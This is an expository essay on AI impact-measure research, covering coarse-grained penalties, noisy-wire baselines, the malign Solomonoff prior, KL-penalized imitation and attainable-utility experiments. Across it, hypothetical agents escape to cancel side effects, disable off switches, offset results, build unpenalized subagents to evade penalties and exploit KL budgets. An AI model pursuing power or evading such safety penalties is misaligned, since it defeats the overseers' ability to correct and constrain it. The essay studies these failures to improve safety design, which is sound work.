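Nobody has to measure the variables, because the AI estimates R itself. The definitions don't have to be perfect either, so the stock exchange figure could be whatever signal comes down a particular wire. The designers only need to leave out variables that directly reveal whether the AI is on, such as its own electricity use. The hope is that an AI could hardly gain great power without disturbing at least one of so many variables.

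The printed formula doesn't quite do this. Suppose there are 20 variables, each behaving like a fair coin. There are about a million possible lists of values, each with a probability of about one in a million. If the AI forces the first variable to come up heads every time, half the lists double in probability and the rest drop to zero. No list's probability changes by more than one in a million, so R is about 0.000001 even though the AI fully controls a variable. Adding more variables makes R even smaller.

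Taking the maximum over variables instead of lists would fix this. Naiff and Goel do so, using the expected size of the largest difference in any variable between the two worlds. But if the coins land independently in the two worlds, one of the billions of variables will almost certainly differ, even when the AI has done nothing. It seems better to compare each variable's probabilities with and without the AI, and then take the largest change. In the example, the forced coin's probabilities change by one half and the other coins' don't change.

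Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) tried a form of coarse-graining in *SafeLife 1.0*, using a small chaotic world based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a grid live or die according to how many of their neighbors are alive, and "spawners" create new live cells at random. To measure side effects, they ran the world with and without the agent and averaged each cell type's density at each location over 1,000 successive states. The deviation depends on how much density must be moved, and how far, to make the two averages match. A disturbed spawner region adds little because it soon refills to about the same density, but a fragile pattern stays missing once the agent destroys it. Even without an agent, random variation between runs produces a deviation of roughly 10% of the number of randomly changing cells, though averaging over more states reduces it.

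This is good evidence that averaging can remove harmless chaos from a deviation measure. The averaging works partly because Wainwright and Eckersley already knew which features of their world mattered. They call the measure "somewhat ad hoc" and recommend it only for testing agents, since an agent trained on it would learn to satisfy that particular test.

### The value of knowing and the evidence needed

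Armstrong and Levinstein have two other measures that avoid listing physical variables. The first asks how much it would help to know whether the AI was on. It uses a large set of utility functions u′, which might include everything people could plausibly care about, and a large set of facts F:

R = max |E(u′|S, X) − E(u′|S, ¬X)|, where the maximum is over all u′ and all subsets S of F

If the AI has a low impact, learning that it was on shouldn't much change the expected value of any u′. The voter's breakfast passes this test, since Alice was about as likely to win either way. But this result depends on F being coarse. If F contains enough detail about the voter's moods, some set S makes the effect of the apricots predictable, and taking the maximum will pick it out. Someone therefore has to decide how coarse F should be, and also choose the utility functions.

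The second measure treats undetectable things as having no impact. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of a nineteenth-century Londoner of whom no record remains. The measure gives an ideal observer a random sample of all the data about the world 50 years after the AI starts. R is the smallest fraction of the data, ρ, at which the observer can expect odds of more than ten to one about whether the AI was on. An AI that remakes the world leaves traces everywhere, so a tiny sample is enough to detect it. ρ is therefore smallest for the AI with the largest impact, and a penalty would have to use something like 1/ρ instead of ρ.

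Detectability is different from harm, though. A harmless mark on every coin would be easy to detect, while the murder of that forgotten Londoner might leave no trace after 50 years.

Yudkowsky has a related worry that if only foreseeable effects count, an AI could release poisons as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. A coarse variable such as the total number of deaths can handle that case, because the total may be predictable even when the victims aren't. A harm too small to stand out in any total would still go uncounted.

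### Seizing control to cancel side effects

In 2012 Yudkowsky objected to an early version of Armstrong's proposals, arguing that a coarse-grained penalty would lead a powerful AI to deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its side effects and force the world back onto its default path. In his example, an AI that only answers questions tells someone that a certain program halts. Seeing the answer makes the person sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI works this out, escapes, and destroys Florida, imitating the hurricane as closely as it can.

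Arbital lists similar cases. An AI that cures cancer might keep the annual number of deaths constant by killing other people. It might quietly build a weather-control system during its first task so that its later tasks wouldn't disturb the weather. It might also spread across galaxies to keep everything in its expected place.

Armstrong responded by using the largest deviation in any variable at any moment, with no averaging. Seizing control of the weather would then count in full when it happened, and putting everything back afterwards would not reduce the measured deviation. He added that the AI can always give no answer, which has a deviation of zero because it looks just like the default. Since the task score has an upper limit, the AI would choose to give no answer rather than incur the penalty for a takeover. He also wanted to include many chaotic variables, so that the AI couldn't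 foresee small effects on them.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, defended this last idea. Suppose a hurricane depends on whether the number of events that occur, out of a million possible ones, is odd or even, and many of those events are random. A sneeze can change whether the hurricane happens, but it barely changes the probability, so the AI would have nothing to cancel. Other participants replied that some large effects are predictable. The answer about the program might settle a theorem that leads to a new source of energy, and refusing to answer might reveal how important the question was.

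Armstrong's response seems to remove most of the reward for a takeover, provided that at least one variable registers the takeover while it is under way. He and Levinstein conceded that an extremely powerful AI might be able to set all the variables to whatever values it liked. The AI would also become less useful as it got better at prediction, because it would foresee large consequences from more of its answers and have to stay silent more often. One participant also noted that any AI that people use will change the distant future a great deal. If the maximum is taken over all of time, every useful plan may therefore receive the same high penalty, unless later differences count for less.

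### Planetary orbits and human lives

All these repairs require somebody to choose the variables. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's example of a choice that ignores human concerns, in which an AI realises that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and that this will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If impact is measured by the mass moved, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial in comparison. Grouping atoms into large objects doesn't help, since planets are themselves large objects. The AI might even kill everyone if that helped it correct the orbits.

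Armstrong concluded that an AI can't be both powerful and safe unless it has human values. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought this went too far. He agreed that "large" and "dangerous" depend on what people value, so any safe AI must know something about those values. But he thought an AI that knows a moderate amount could ask people about the difficult cases, as a good assistant would.

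Naiff and Goel also think that a measure of impact doesn't need a full account of human values. It has to be accurate only for small impacts, since the agent is supposed to keep its impact small, and it can safely overestimate. It can also use stand-ins for what people value. People may not care about the moon for its own sake, but its disappearance would change many things they do care about, so the measure can include the moon. Where people disagree, Naiff and Goel suggest using the highest estimate of impact that anyone gives. This is cautious, but a single person who cared deeply about planetary orbits would bring back the original problem.

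## Conditioning a simplicity prior on the agent being absent

The search for the nearest world favored blank worlds because crude edits have short descriptions. Another approach avoids picking a single world. It starts by assigning a probability to every possible history, with higher probabilities for simpler ones. The designers then discard the histories in which the agent started, scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add to 100%, and use all the remaining histories as the baseline.

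### The prior and the condition

The Solomonoff prior can supply these probabilities. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, define it using a collection of theories. Each theory is a program that reads the history so far and gives probabilities for what comes next, and the collection contains essentially every theory that a computer can run. If ℓ(ν) is the length in bits of the program for theory ν, the theory's weight is

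w(ν) = 2^(−ℓ(ν))

The prior probability of a history x is the weighted average of the probabilities that the theories give it:

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x), where the sum runs over all theories ν

The weights can add up to 1 only if no complete program in the programming language is the beginning of another. ξ(x) is also the chance that a universal computer would print a string beginning with x if someone chose each bit of its program by tossing a coin. After people observe x, each theory's weight becomes proportional to w(ν)ν(x), so theories that predicted the observations badly lose weight to those that predicted them well.

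Let X be the event that the agent starts, and ¬X the event that it doesn't. Conditioning on ¬X treats it as one more observation. It multiplies each theory's weight by the probability the theory gave to ¬X, then rescales the results.

Minimal change instead takes a history in which the agent started and alters it just enough to keep the agent off. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a citywide power cut keeps the agent off, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that a blown fuse does. Conditioning on ¬X makes the power cut about 91% likely. The baseline is then mostly a city without electricity, and an agent that blacked out the city would be moving the world toward the baseline. Under minimal change, the baseline would be the ordinary day on which the agent ran, altered only by a blown fuse that kept the agent off.

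Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge this difference. They note that counterfactual suppositions may be better for learning what X causes, rather than what it is evidence for, but they use conditional probability to keep things simple.

Conditioning also goes wrong if the true laws rule out ¬X. In the toy world, the law and the earlier history together imply that the power bit is 1. The true theory therefore gives ¬X probability zero, so conditioning eliminates that theory. Only theories that make an exception to the law remain, and the blank world again outweighs the flip world.

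### Starting the agent through a noisy wire

Stuart Armstrong (2012), in *The mathematics of reduced impact*, proposed a way to make ¬X possible under the true laws. A powerful "master" AI's only action is to write the source code of a "disciple" AI that will do the work. The code travels along a wire, where a random event has a small chance of erasing it. The master predicts the future twice, first assuming the code arrives and then assuming it doesn't, and the impact penalty depends on the difference between the two predictions. In Armstrong and Levinstein's later version, the wire carries a starting signal through an unstable gas that occasionally blocks it.

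With this device, designers no longer have to choose between a blown fuse and an operator who hires human painters, because the gas is the reason the agent stayed off. This requires ¬X to mean that the gas blocked the signal. If ¬X meant only that the agent is off, a power cut could again be the reason. Random noise also gives no information about the rest of the world. By contrast, a commenter on Armstrong's post described a case where the decision is made by a politician who has promised to start the AI. A refusal might then be a sign that the politician has a brain tumor, and the baseline would include the tumor too.

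The timing also matters, because an agent that was already running would have to assume that it was off while seeing the results of its own actions. Armstrong's master avoids this by making both predictions before the code enters the wire. Armstrong and Levinstein discuss a similar case where two robots each assume that the other is inactive and then meet. They expect the robots to come up with complicated explanations and their behavior to become undefined.

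As with the blown fuse, the operators would probably try again after a failure. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that other methods could make the AI ignore such attempts, but they don't work this out.

Armstrong also considered measuring the difference between the two futures by description length. The two futures should be about equally complex, and someone who knew the future with the disciple should need only a short description to get the future without it. He saw that the shortest description of the future with the disciple might be the master's source code and the fact that the code arrived. The 40-bit program that replays history with the agent switched on raises the same problem. He tentatively proposed requiring much shorter descriptions, which would have to leave out detail.

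### How likely the noise has to be

Suppose the gas blocks the signal with a probability of 2^−40, or about one in a trillion. The true theory, T, gives ¬X this probability. A rival theory, T′, has the same laws until the signal enters the gas, after which no electric current flows anywhere, so the signal is certain to fail. Suppose also that the program for T′ is 30 bits longer than the program for T. Both theories fit all past observations equally well, so before the launch the odds are about a billion to one in favor of T. Testing the agent's ordinary predictions would not reveal T′.

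Conditioning on ¬X multiplies the weight of T′ by 1 and the weight of T by 2^−40. The odds in favor of T′ become

2^(−30) / 2^(−40) = 2^10 = 1,024

The baseline is now 99.9% a world in which electricity has stopped working. An agent could disable every power grid on Earth and stay close to that default. The result depends on how rare the noise is:

| Chance that the gas blocks the signal | Odds between the theories, given ¬X |
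|---|---|
| 2^−40 (one in a trillion) | 1,024 to 1 for T′ |
| 2^−30 (one in a billion) | Even |
| 2^−20 (one in a million) | About 1,000 to 1 for T |
| 1/2 | About 537 million to 1 for T |

There may be many rivals. Let rival i be k_i bits longer than T and give the failure a probability of q_i, and let p be the probability of failure under T. After conditioning, the odds in favor of changed laws are

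S/p, where S = Σ q_i 2^(−k_i)

To keep the share of such worlds below a small fraction ε, p must exceed roughly S/ε. With a single 30-bit rival and a limit of 1%, the gas must block at least one signal in about 11 million. Ordinary noise must therefore be a far more likely cause of the failure than a change in the laws of nature.

Armstrong and Levinstein want X to be almost certain, since the designers built the AI to use it. They argue that this does no harm because a conditional probability doesn't depend on how probable the condition is. That is correct within one theory but not for a mixture of theories, because the rarer the noise is under T, the more weight T loses to other theories when we condition on the noise.

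The 30-bit figure is invented. The real figure would depend on the reference machine and on how briefly a program can specify the moment of the launch. If a rival needed only 15 extra bits, the gas would have to block at least one signal in about 330. Testing the wire a million times beforehand wouldn't help, because T′ makes the same predictions as T for every test.

Designers could make the noise so common that half of all launches would fail. But if operators tried again the next morning, the default would become a world where the agent starts a day late. To avoid that, operators would have to leave the agent off for as long as the penalty measures its effects.

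A cheaper repair is to condition inside each theory separately. If e is the evidence from before the launch, the baseline probability of a history h would be

Σ w(ν|e) ν(h|e, ¬X)

The weights stay as they were before anyone assumed ¬X, so T keeps its advantage of a billion to one however rare the noise is, as long as the noise has a nonzero probability under T. This method is closer to counterfactual supposition than ordinary conditioning is, because it holds the laws fixed. But it relies on a distinction between laws and events that isn't part of the prior. A single program could contain both T and T′, with a built-in chance of one in a billion that T′ is true, and conditioning inside that program would bring back the odds of 1,024 to 1. But the program would have to contain the extra 30 bits and an instruction for mixing the two theories, so its weight should be tiny.

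### Simple universes with inhabitants

T′ was a crude edit to the laws of nature. Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that some short theories are dangerous for a stranger reason, which is that they contain intelligent beings who would choose the predictions to suit themselves. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, expanded the argument. It has roughly four premises:

1. Very short programs can run entire universes, because the Solomonoff prior counts a program's length and ignores its running time. Xu estimates that a program for Conway's Game of Life, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a rule for reading off the output might take about 16 bytes altogether. He gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range.
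2. Some of these universes produce beings with goals, who gradually gain control of their surroundings.
3. Some of these beings work out that people in other universes use the Solomonoff prior to make decisions. They simulate those people and take control of whatever part of their own universe a short program would read as output. They make it match the people's observations, and then depart from accuracy when an important decision comes up.
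4. The theory that contains these beings can have more weight than the honest theory. The honest program has to run our universe and also specify where in it the observations come from. The beings can concentrate on universes whose reference machine favors them, which Xu guesses is worth a factor of a million to a billion. They can also concentrate on important decisions, for perhaps another factor of a thousand. Together these come to about 30 to 40 bits.

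The first premise fails if the prior also penalizes running time, because the beings need a very long time to evolve and learn physics. Xu thinks this might help, although some universe could have very fast inhabitants. He also reports an argument by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger that a fast program can search for and run less efficient ones.

Several objections concern the third premise. The simplest way to read output from a universe might be to start at its first moment, long before anyone is alive to interfere. Christiano replies that the honest theory also has to specify when the observations begin, and only the comparison between the theories matters. Another objection is that the simulations would use up resources the beings could spend on other things. Xu answers that the resources needed are fairly fixed, while the number of universes they could influence is large. Finally,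 if many civilizations want different things, their efforts might cancel out. Xu expects that the simplest universe would usually dominate any particular decision, because weights fall quickly with length.

One objection to the fourth premise is that a program that predicts well and then switches must be longer than one that never switches. That is true of T′, which uses 30 bits to specify its change of laws. Xu replies that the beings decide when to switch, so the program doesn't have to contain the decision. It is harder to answer a commenter's objection that nobody has estimated how the number of such universes among programs of a given length compares with the number of people who use the prior.

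Another reader pointed out that enough data corrects Solomonoff predictions, so beings who distort them eventually lose their influence. Someone replied that the beings could distort only the important decisions on which nobody gets feedback.

A default world is an extreme case of this, because nobody ever gets feedback on it. The beings could correctly predict everything that can be checked and still describe whatever default world suited them. The impact penalty would then push the agent toward that world. Rare noise would make this easier. If the gas blocks one signal in a trillion, a theory on which the signal is certain to fail gains a 40-bit advantage over the true theory in the baseline. If the gas blocks half of all signals, the advantage is only one bit. The beings would lose all influence over later predictions when the signal arrived, but the master would already have calculated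 the penalty.

Xu suggests making the choice of reference machine depend on very precise historical data, so that the beings would need a lot of computation to predict which machine people would use. One commenter traced the problem to "bridge rules", the part of a theory that connects the laws of a universe to one observer's data, and thought that a prior without them would remove most of the beings' advantage. A 2024 forum post, *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, attributes the problem to relying on probabilities alone. In its example, an AI that answers questions concludes that it is probably in a simulation that takes little computation to run, and so predicts what the simulators would show it. The post recommends weighing each possibility by how much the decision would matter if that possibility were true, which would give such simulations little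 influence. It also concedes that this probably doesn't matter in practice for now.

### Imitating a trusted person

Cohen and colleagues found a related problem with a baseline that describes behavior instead of worlds. Developers who train a language model to earn rewards commonly penalize it for moving away from a base policy, a model that imitates trusted people. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new policy π from the base policy β, written KL(π‖β). It is meant to keep the trained model from doing anything those people wouldn't do.

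An agent that stays close to an imitation of a person can still diverge from the person. Suppose the person never takes a certain action, and both the imitator and the trained agent take it one time in a million. The agent then has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

Theorem 1 concerns an imitator that uses the Solomonoff prior, ξ. Let E be an event that has just happened for the first time, after a history x. Let U be the agent's utility function and v any value below the best that the agent could expect. Then some policy π has an expected value above v and, in bits,

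KL(π‖ξ) < K(E) + K(U) + K(v ξ(x)) + d

The printed theorem divides the right-hand side by log 2, which makes the bound slightly looser than the proof allows. The constant d covers the code for a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few "if" statements. The divergence covers the agent's whole remaining lifetime.

The proof modifies each program in the imitator's mixture so that it behaves like the original until E happens, then searches for a policy worth more than v and follows it. This change adds at most Δ bits to the program's length, where Δ is the right-hand side of the formula. The two versions make identical predictions before E, so no amount of training data can separate them. The modified programs therefore hold at least 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight when E happens, and an agent that follows that near-optimal policy incurs a penalty of at most Δ bits. T′ has the same structure,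 since it copies the true theory exactly until a new event and then differs.

If Δ were 100 bits, the agent's total penalty would be at most 100 bits, or an average of 0.0001 bits per action over a million actions. It could imitate people without penalty while it waited for a suitable event. More training data makes simple new events only slightly rarer. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

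They tested part of the argument on the language model Mixtral-8x7B. The trained agent played a teacher, and the untrained model played a student. The agent got more reward when a separate model rated the student's replies as more positive. Each conversation had 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats, about 14 or 29 bits. The agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half of the maximum reward, and once silence had become the pattern, the base model made further silence likely. The agent therefore used most of its KL budget early and needed little of it to stay silent.

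A budget of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 22,000 to 1. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. GPT-3.5 chose the base model's transcript over the 10-nat agent's in 85% of comparisons and over the 20-nat agent's in 89%. Doubling the length of the conversations without raising the total budget left silence about as frequent for the 10-nat agent and made it more frequent for the 20-nat agent.

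The experiment supports the claim that an agent can easily redirect an imitator into simple behavior that people wouldn't show. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't test whether near-optimal policies are simple *because* they are near-optimal, and both the model and the training were too weak to produce the failure the theorem describes. The theorem concerns an idealized predictor that nobody can build. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) published a later version at a conference on uncertainty in AI, with the same main conclusions.

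Their remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of the most credible theories about the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. If the true theory is in the set, the imitator never makes an action more likely than the person would, so a KL limit relative to the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit relative to the person. If the threshold for entering the set is low enough, the true theory stays in it with high probability. Requests for help become rare over time. However, nobody knows how to approximate the method efficiently, and it may prevent an agent from doing much better than people.

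In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a reader suggested applying the KL penalty at several scales, for example to summaries of a text as well as to its individual tokens. A silent teacher might look much stranger in a summary than it does token by token. The reader noted that this would need testing.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, instead design an agent that believes very large negative rewards are possible, although the true rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of high rewards, it avoids novel schemes that might end badly, and it hands control to a mentor when its own plans look too risky. They prove that the agent won't trigger a given simple event before a mentor has done so, but leave computable versions to future work.

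Pessimism could also protect a default world. The designers could keep every theory whose weight before the launch exceeds some threshold, measure the agent's impact against each theory's version of ¬X, and use the highest result. With a weight of one in a billion, T′ would fall below most thresholds, and even if it didn't, it could only raise the penalty. Asking for help is harder to apply here, because no mentor has seen the world in which the agent never started.

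## Relative reachability and attainable utility

Finding a program-length baseline requires searching through every world a program can describe, and that search turned up blank worlds and simulated civilizations. If the agent has an action that does nothing, such as standing still or sending an empty message, designers can avoid this search by simulating that action and using whatever follows as the default world. Researchers who take this approach also compare worlds by what the agent could still achieve from each, rather than by how much the worlds resemble each other.

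*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* applies Armstrong and Levinstein's formula at every step, with β in place of μ. The penalty is β d(s_t; s′_t), where s_t is the state of the world at step t, s′_t is the baseline state and d is the deviation measure.

### Three baselines

Krakovna and her colleagues compare three choices of s′_t:

- The starting-state baseline is s_0, the state in which the agent began.
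- The inaction baseline is s_t^(0), the state at step t if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is s_t^(t−1), the state at step t if the agent had acted as it really did up to step t − 1 and then done nothing for one step.

The two inaction baselines do well on the four tests for a default world. They leave the past unchanged up to a known step. The laws still hold, because doing nothing is one of the agent's ordinary actions and has its usual consequences. The simulation gives a definite answer, either one state or a set of states with probabilities. In Pearl's terms, the designers intervene on the agent's action. The starting-state baseline does worse because it amounts to a world where time has stopped.

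Lindner and colleagues point out that doing nothing isn't quite the same as being absent. An idle robot can still block a doorway. Armstrong and Levinstein's default, in which nobody ever turns the AI on, would count the blocked doorway as an effect, but a do-nothing baseline wouldn't.

### Relative reachability

The reachability of a state y from a state x is

R(x; y) = max E[γ_r^N]

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and the maximum is over everything the agent might do. The discount γ_r is at most 1. If it equals 1, R is the highest probability with which the agent could ever reach y. Relative reachability is the average loss over all states:

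d_RR(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0), where the sum runs over every state s

Suppose there are four states, all reachable from the baseline, and the agent's last action has cut one off. Without discounting, three terms of the sum are 0 and one is 1, so the deviation is 0.25. If γ_r is 0.9 and the lost state was two steps from the baseline, the deviation is 0.81/4, or about 0.2, provided the other distances haven't changed.

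An older measure, unreachability, depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state itself. Its value is 1 after any irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred without increasing its penalty. Relative reachability would penalize breaking a hundred vases more than breaking one.

The size of the deviation depends on how the designers describe the world. If a room has a hundred vases and a state records only which ones are intact, breaking one vase cuts off the half of all states in which it is intact, so the deviation is 0.5. Breaking a second raises it to 0.75. After ten broken vases it is about 0.999, and breaking the other ninety adds less than 0.001 in total. If the states also recorded whether a certain floor tile had a scratch, a permanent scratch would produce a deviation of 0.5, the same as breaking the first vase.

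### Attainable utility

Alexander Turner and his colleagues replaced the states with goals. Attainable utility preservation starts from a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be quite arbitrary, and compares how well the agent could do at each. If V_r(s) is the most reward that the agent could collect from state s under reward function r, and 𝓡 is the set of reward functions, then

d_AU(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|𝓡|) Σ |V_r(s′_t) − V_r(s_t)|

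In the four-state example, with one goal for reaching each state, the deviation is again 0.25. The two measures differ when an action makes a state reachable that was unreachable in the baseline. Relative reachability does not count this gain, but attainable utility counts it as 0.25. With a separate goal for keeping each of the hundred vases intact, each broken vase adds 0.01 to the deviation, whether it is the first or the ninetieth.

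Turner's version usually divides the total change by what the agent could have achieved after doing nothing. Naiff and Goel give it as

Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ |Q_i(s, ∅)|

where Q_i(s, a) is the best score the agent could get on goal i after taking action a, and ∅ is the do-nothing action.

Counting gains is meant to stop the agent from acquiring power, because power helps with nearly every goal. In an example Turner gave in 2018, an agent with an off switch assigns a 95% probability to a person shutting it down. It has three auxiliary goals, each worth 1 if it stays on and 0 if it doesn't, so disabling the switch raises the expected value of each by 0.95. Turner divided the average change by the impact of a small reference action, 0.5 in this example, which gives a penalty of 1.9. The task can never be worth more than 1, so the agent doesn't disable the switch.

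The measure also seems to handle the pink cars. After an ordinary paint job, the agent could pursue nearly any other goal about as well as before. Self-replicating nanomachines would change how well it could pursue almost every goal, either by using up the materials or by putting them under the agent's control.

Attainable utility also handles chaos better than relative reachability. Boiling a kettle rearranges the air so thoroughly that the agent could never reach the exact states that were reachable from the baseline, so a relative reachability penalty over exact states would be near its maximum for any action. Attainable utility measures how well the agent can achieve goals such as keeping a vase intact, and the agent can still do that after the air has been rearranged. A coarse description of states would help relative reachability in the same way.

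The stepwise baseline needs one addition to either measure. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is intact at that step. By the time it falls off the end, the baseline also contains a vase that is about to break. Krakovna and colleagues therefore let both worlds run on with the agent doing nothing, and compare weighted averages over the future:

RV(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^k V(s_k), where s_k is the state after k further steps of doing nothing

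If γ = 0.9 and a vase breaks two steps after an action, the goal of keeping it intact has a value of 1 for two steps and 0 afterwards, which gives a discounted average of 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19. In the world where the vase never went on the belt, the average is 1. The action therefore receives a penalty for a loss of 0.81 on that goal.

### Sushi, a vase and a box

Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations in small gridworlds. The agents learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes, and the results are averages over 20 runs. A score of 1 means the agent did what the designers wanted, and 0 means it did what they feared. Relative reachability, with discounting, behaved as follows:

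| World | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi on a belt | Takes a person's food away | Safe | Safe |
| Vase on a belt | Safe | Rescues the vase, then puts it back | Safe |
| Box in a corridor | Safe | Safe | Safe |

In the sushi world, a belt carries a dish toward a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal square. The agent can take the dish off the belt on the way without losing any time. Once somebody eats the sushi, the starting state cannot be restored, so an agent with a starting-state baseline prevents the meal. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. With this baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

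In the vase world, the agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off a belt before it falls. Under the inaction baseline the vase breaks, so an intact vase is a deviation. The agent collects its points, then puts the vase back on the belt and lets it break, which is called offsetting. With discounting, the intact vase counts as a loss because states with a broken vase take longer to reach. Without discounting, and with only losses counted, the agent leaves the rescued vase intact, since it could still break it at any time. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to offset because it compares each change with doing nothing only once, when the change happens.

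The box world tests the deviation measure. The agent must push a box out of its way, and the shortest route leaves the box stuck in a corner. Every push is irreversible, so unreachability does not favor the push that avoids the corner, and it scored 0 with all three baselines. Relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1 with all three.

A fourth world had an off switch, and Krakovna and colleagues could test it with only the first two baselines. Under the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses, but not when it also counted gains. The researchers add that counting gains can discourage the agent from making improvements people would want.

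These experiments are good evidence about which incentives each combination creates, but weaker evidence that the method would work elsewhere. The researchers could simulate the do-nothing action perfectly, and they picked the best β for each penalty in each world using a measure of performance the agent never saw. In 2020 Turner and two colleagues applied attainable utility preservation to the larger, chaotic worlds of SafeLife.

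### When undoing is wanted

Offsetting isn't always bad. Lindner and colleagues discuss Krakovna's example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't cancel that penalty. If the measure also penalizes gains, closing the door should add a further penalty, because it saves a vase that would otherwise have broken.

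Lindner and colleagues propose that undoing is good when it reverses something the agent did only as a means to the task, such as opening the door, and bad when it reverses what the task was meant to achieve, such as keeping the vase intact. An agent that paints cars should take off the masking tape afterwards but shouldn't paint the cars grey again. The inaction baseline encourages both kinds of undoing and the stepwise inaction baseline encourages neither, so both fail to make this distinction.

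Krakovna and others tried a different approach in 2020, the future-tasks method. It rewards the agent for staying able to do tasks that somebody might give it later. In a world without randomness, Naiff and Goel's version of the formula gives a bonus for each possible future task, proportional to

γ^max(N, N′)

where N is the number of steps the task would take from the current state and N′ is the number it would take from the baseline. The agent gets credit only for tasks that would be possible in both worlds, and the slower world sets the amount. If the sushi gets eaten in the default world, N′ is infinite for any task that needs the sushi. The bonus for that task is then zero whatever the agent does, and it has no reason to save the dish.

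This is another form of relative reachability, which charges γ^N′ − γ^max(N, N′) for the same task. The first term depends only on the baseline, so the agent can't change it, and reducing the charge is equivalent to raising the bonus.

To deal with offsetting, Krakovna's group used the inaction baseline, which allows all undoing, but kept rewarding the agent for as long as the task stayed done. An agent that put the vase back on the belt would stop earning reward. Lindner and colleagues have three objections. A reward large enough to protect the finished task may also make the agent ignore harm that the task causes once finished. Some tasks, such as keeping a building warm, never finish. And an agent that earns reward for as long as it runs has a reason to resist being shut down.

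Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the agent plans several steps at once and compares carrying out the whole plan with doing nothing from the start of the plan. It would then have a reason to close the door before it leaves, but not to reverse something it did last year, which people may have come to rely on. This seems the most practical of the proposals, though someone has to choose how many steps each plan covers, and the comparison leaves out harm that appears after the plan ends.

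### When doing nothing causes a crash

A self-driving car that does nothing on a winding road will soon run off it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a stepwise baseline would therefore include a crash at every moment, so the agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Lindner and colleagues add that the inaction baseline has the same flaw if the agent takes over a car already in motion.

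A measure that counts gains makes this worse. Suppose the car's attainable value for each auxiliary goal is 1 (full achievement) if it stays on the road and 0.01 if it crashes. Turner's scaled penalty for steering is then 0.99/0.01 = 99. Even if the designers multiply that penalty by 0.1, the agent loses 9.9 points by staying on the road, so it would do better to crash if its task is worth 1 point.

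Designers could replace the do-nothing baseline with a policy they know to be safe, such as following the lane or pulling over. Lindner and colleagues consider designing such policies an open problem for any task that needs continuous control. Another possible baseline is handing control to a person. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a similar reference point from Vanessa Kosoy, the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to a human. Kosoy uses it to judge performance rather than impact.

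What counts as doing nothing also depends on the controls. The default is a crash if an empty signal releases the steering wheel, but an uneventful drive if it keeps the car following the lane. An engineer who designs the interface therefore chooses the baseline, perhaps without realizing it.

### Subagents

Relative reachability and attainable utility both measure what *the agent* can do. Naiff and Goel call such measures indexical, and report that an agent can evade them by building a subagent that shares its task but has no impact penalty. The agent then weakens itself until its abilities match the baseline. If doing nothing would have left it able to achieve each auxiliary goal half as well as possible, it might disable its own arms until it is back at one half. The measured change in its abilities is then zero, but the subagent can still take over the factory.

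The trick works only against penalties on gaining ability. A penalty on losing ability still applies, because building a subagent doesn't restore what the agent itself can no longer reach. The subagent must also be outside the agent's control once it starts acting, or its abilities would count as the agent's own. Naiff and Goel judge that these conditions do little to prevent the agent from gaining power.

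When Turner introduced the method in 2018, he expected it to penalize an agent about as much for creating a powerful successor as for becoming powerful itself. The subagent result undermines that expectation. A measure of what *people* could still achieve would reflect the takeover, since no one else can use a factory that the subagent controls. Turner considered such a measure but thought it too complicated, so he used the agent's abilities as a stand-in.

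### Weighting goals by program length

Someone also has to decide which states or goals count, and how much. Relative reachability gives every state the same weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding weights learned from human feedback, because people value access to some states much more than others. Program length could supply weights without asking anyone, and Turner's 2018 version used it for this. Leaving out some detail about timing, the penalty was

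Σ 2^(−ℓ(u)) |Q_u(∅) − Q_u(a)|

where the sum runs over every utility function u that a computer can calculate from the agent's actions and observations, and ℓ(u) is the length of its program. These are the weights of the Solomonoff prior, applied to goals instead of theories.

Weights based on description length favor goals that are easy to program. One of the simplest assigns a utility of 1 as long as the agent stays switched on. Another assigns a utility equal to the fraction of ones in the agent's input. How well the agent can achieve these goals depends on its ability to protect itself and control what it observes. Turner argued that such goals are enough to measure impact, since resources and freedom of action help with almost any goal, even a meaningless one. This argument is plausible for an attempted takeover.

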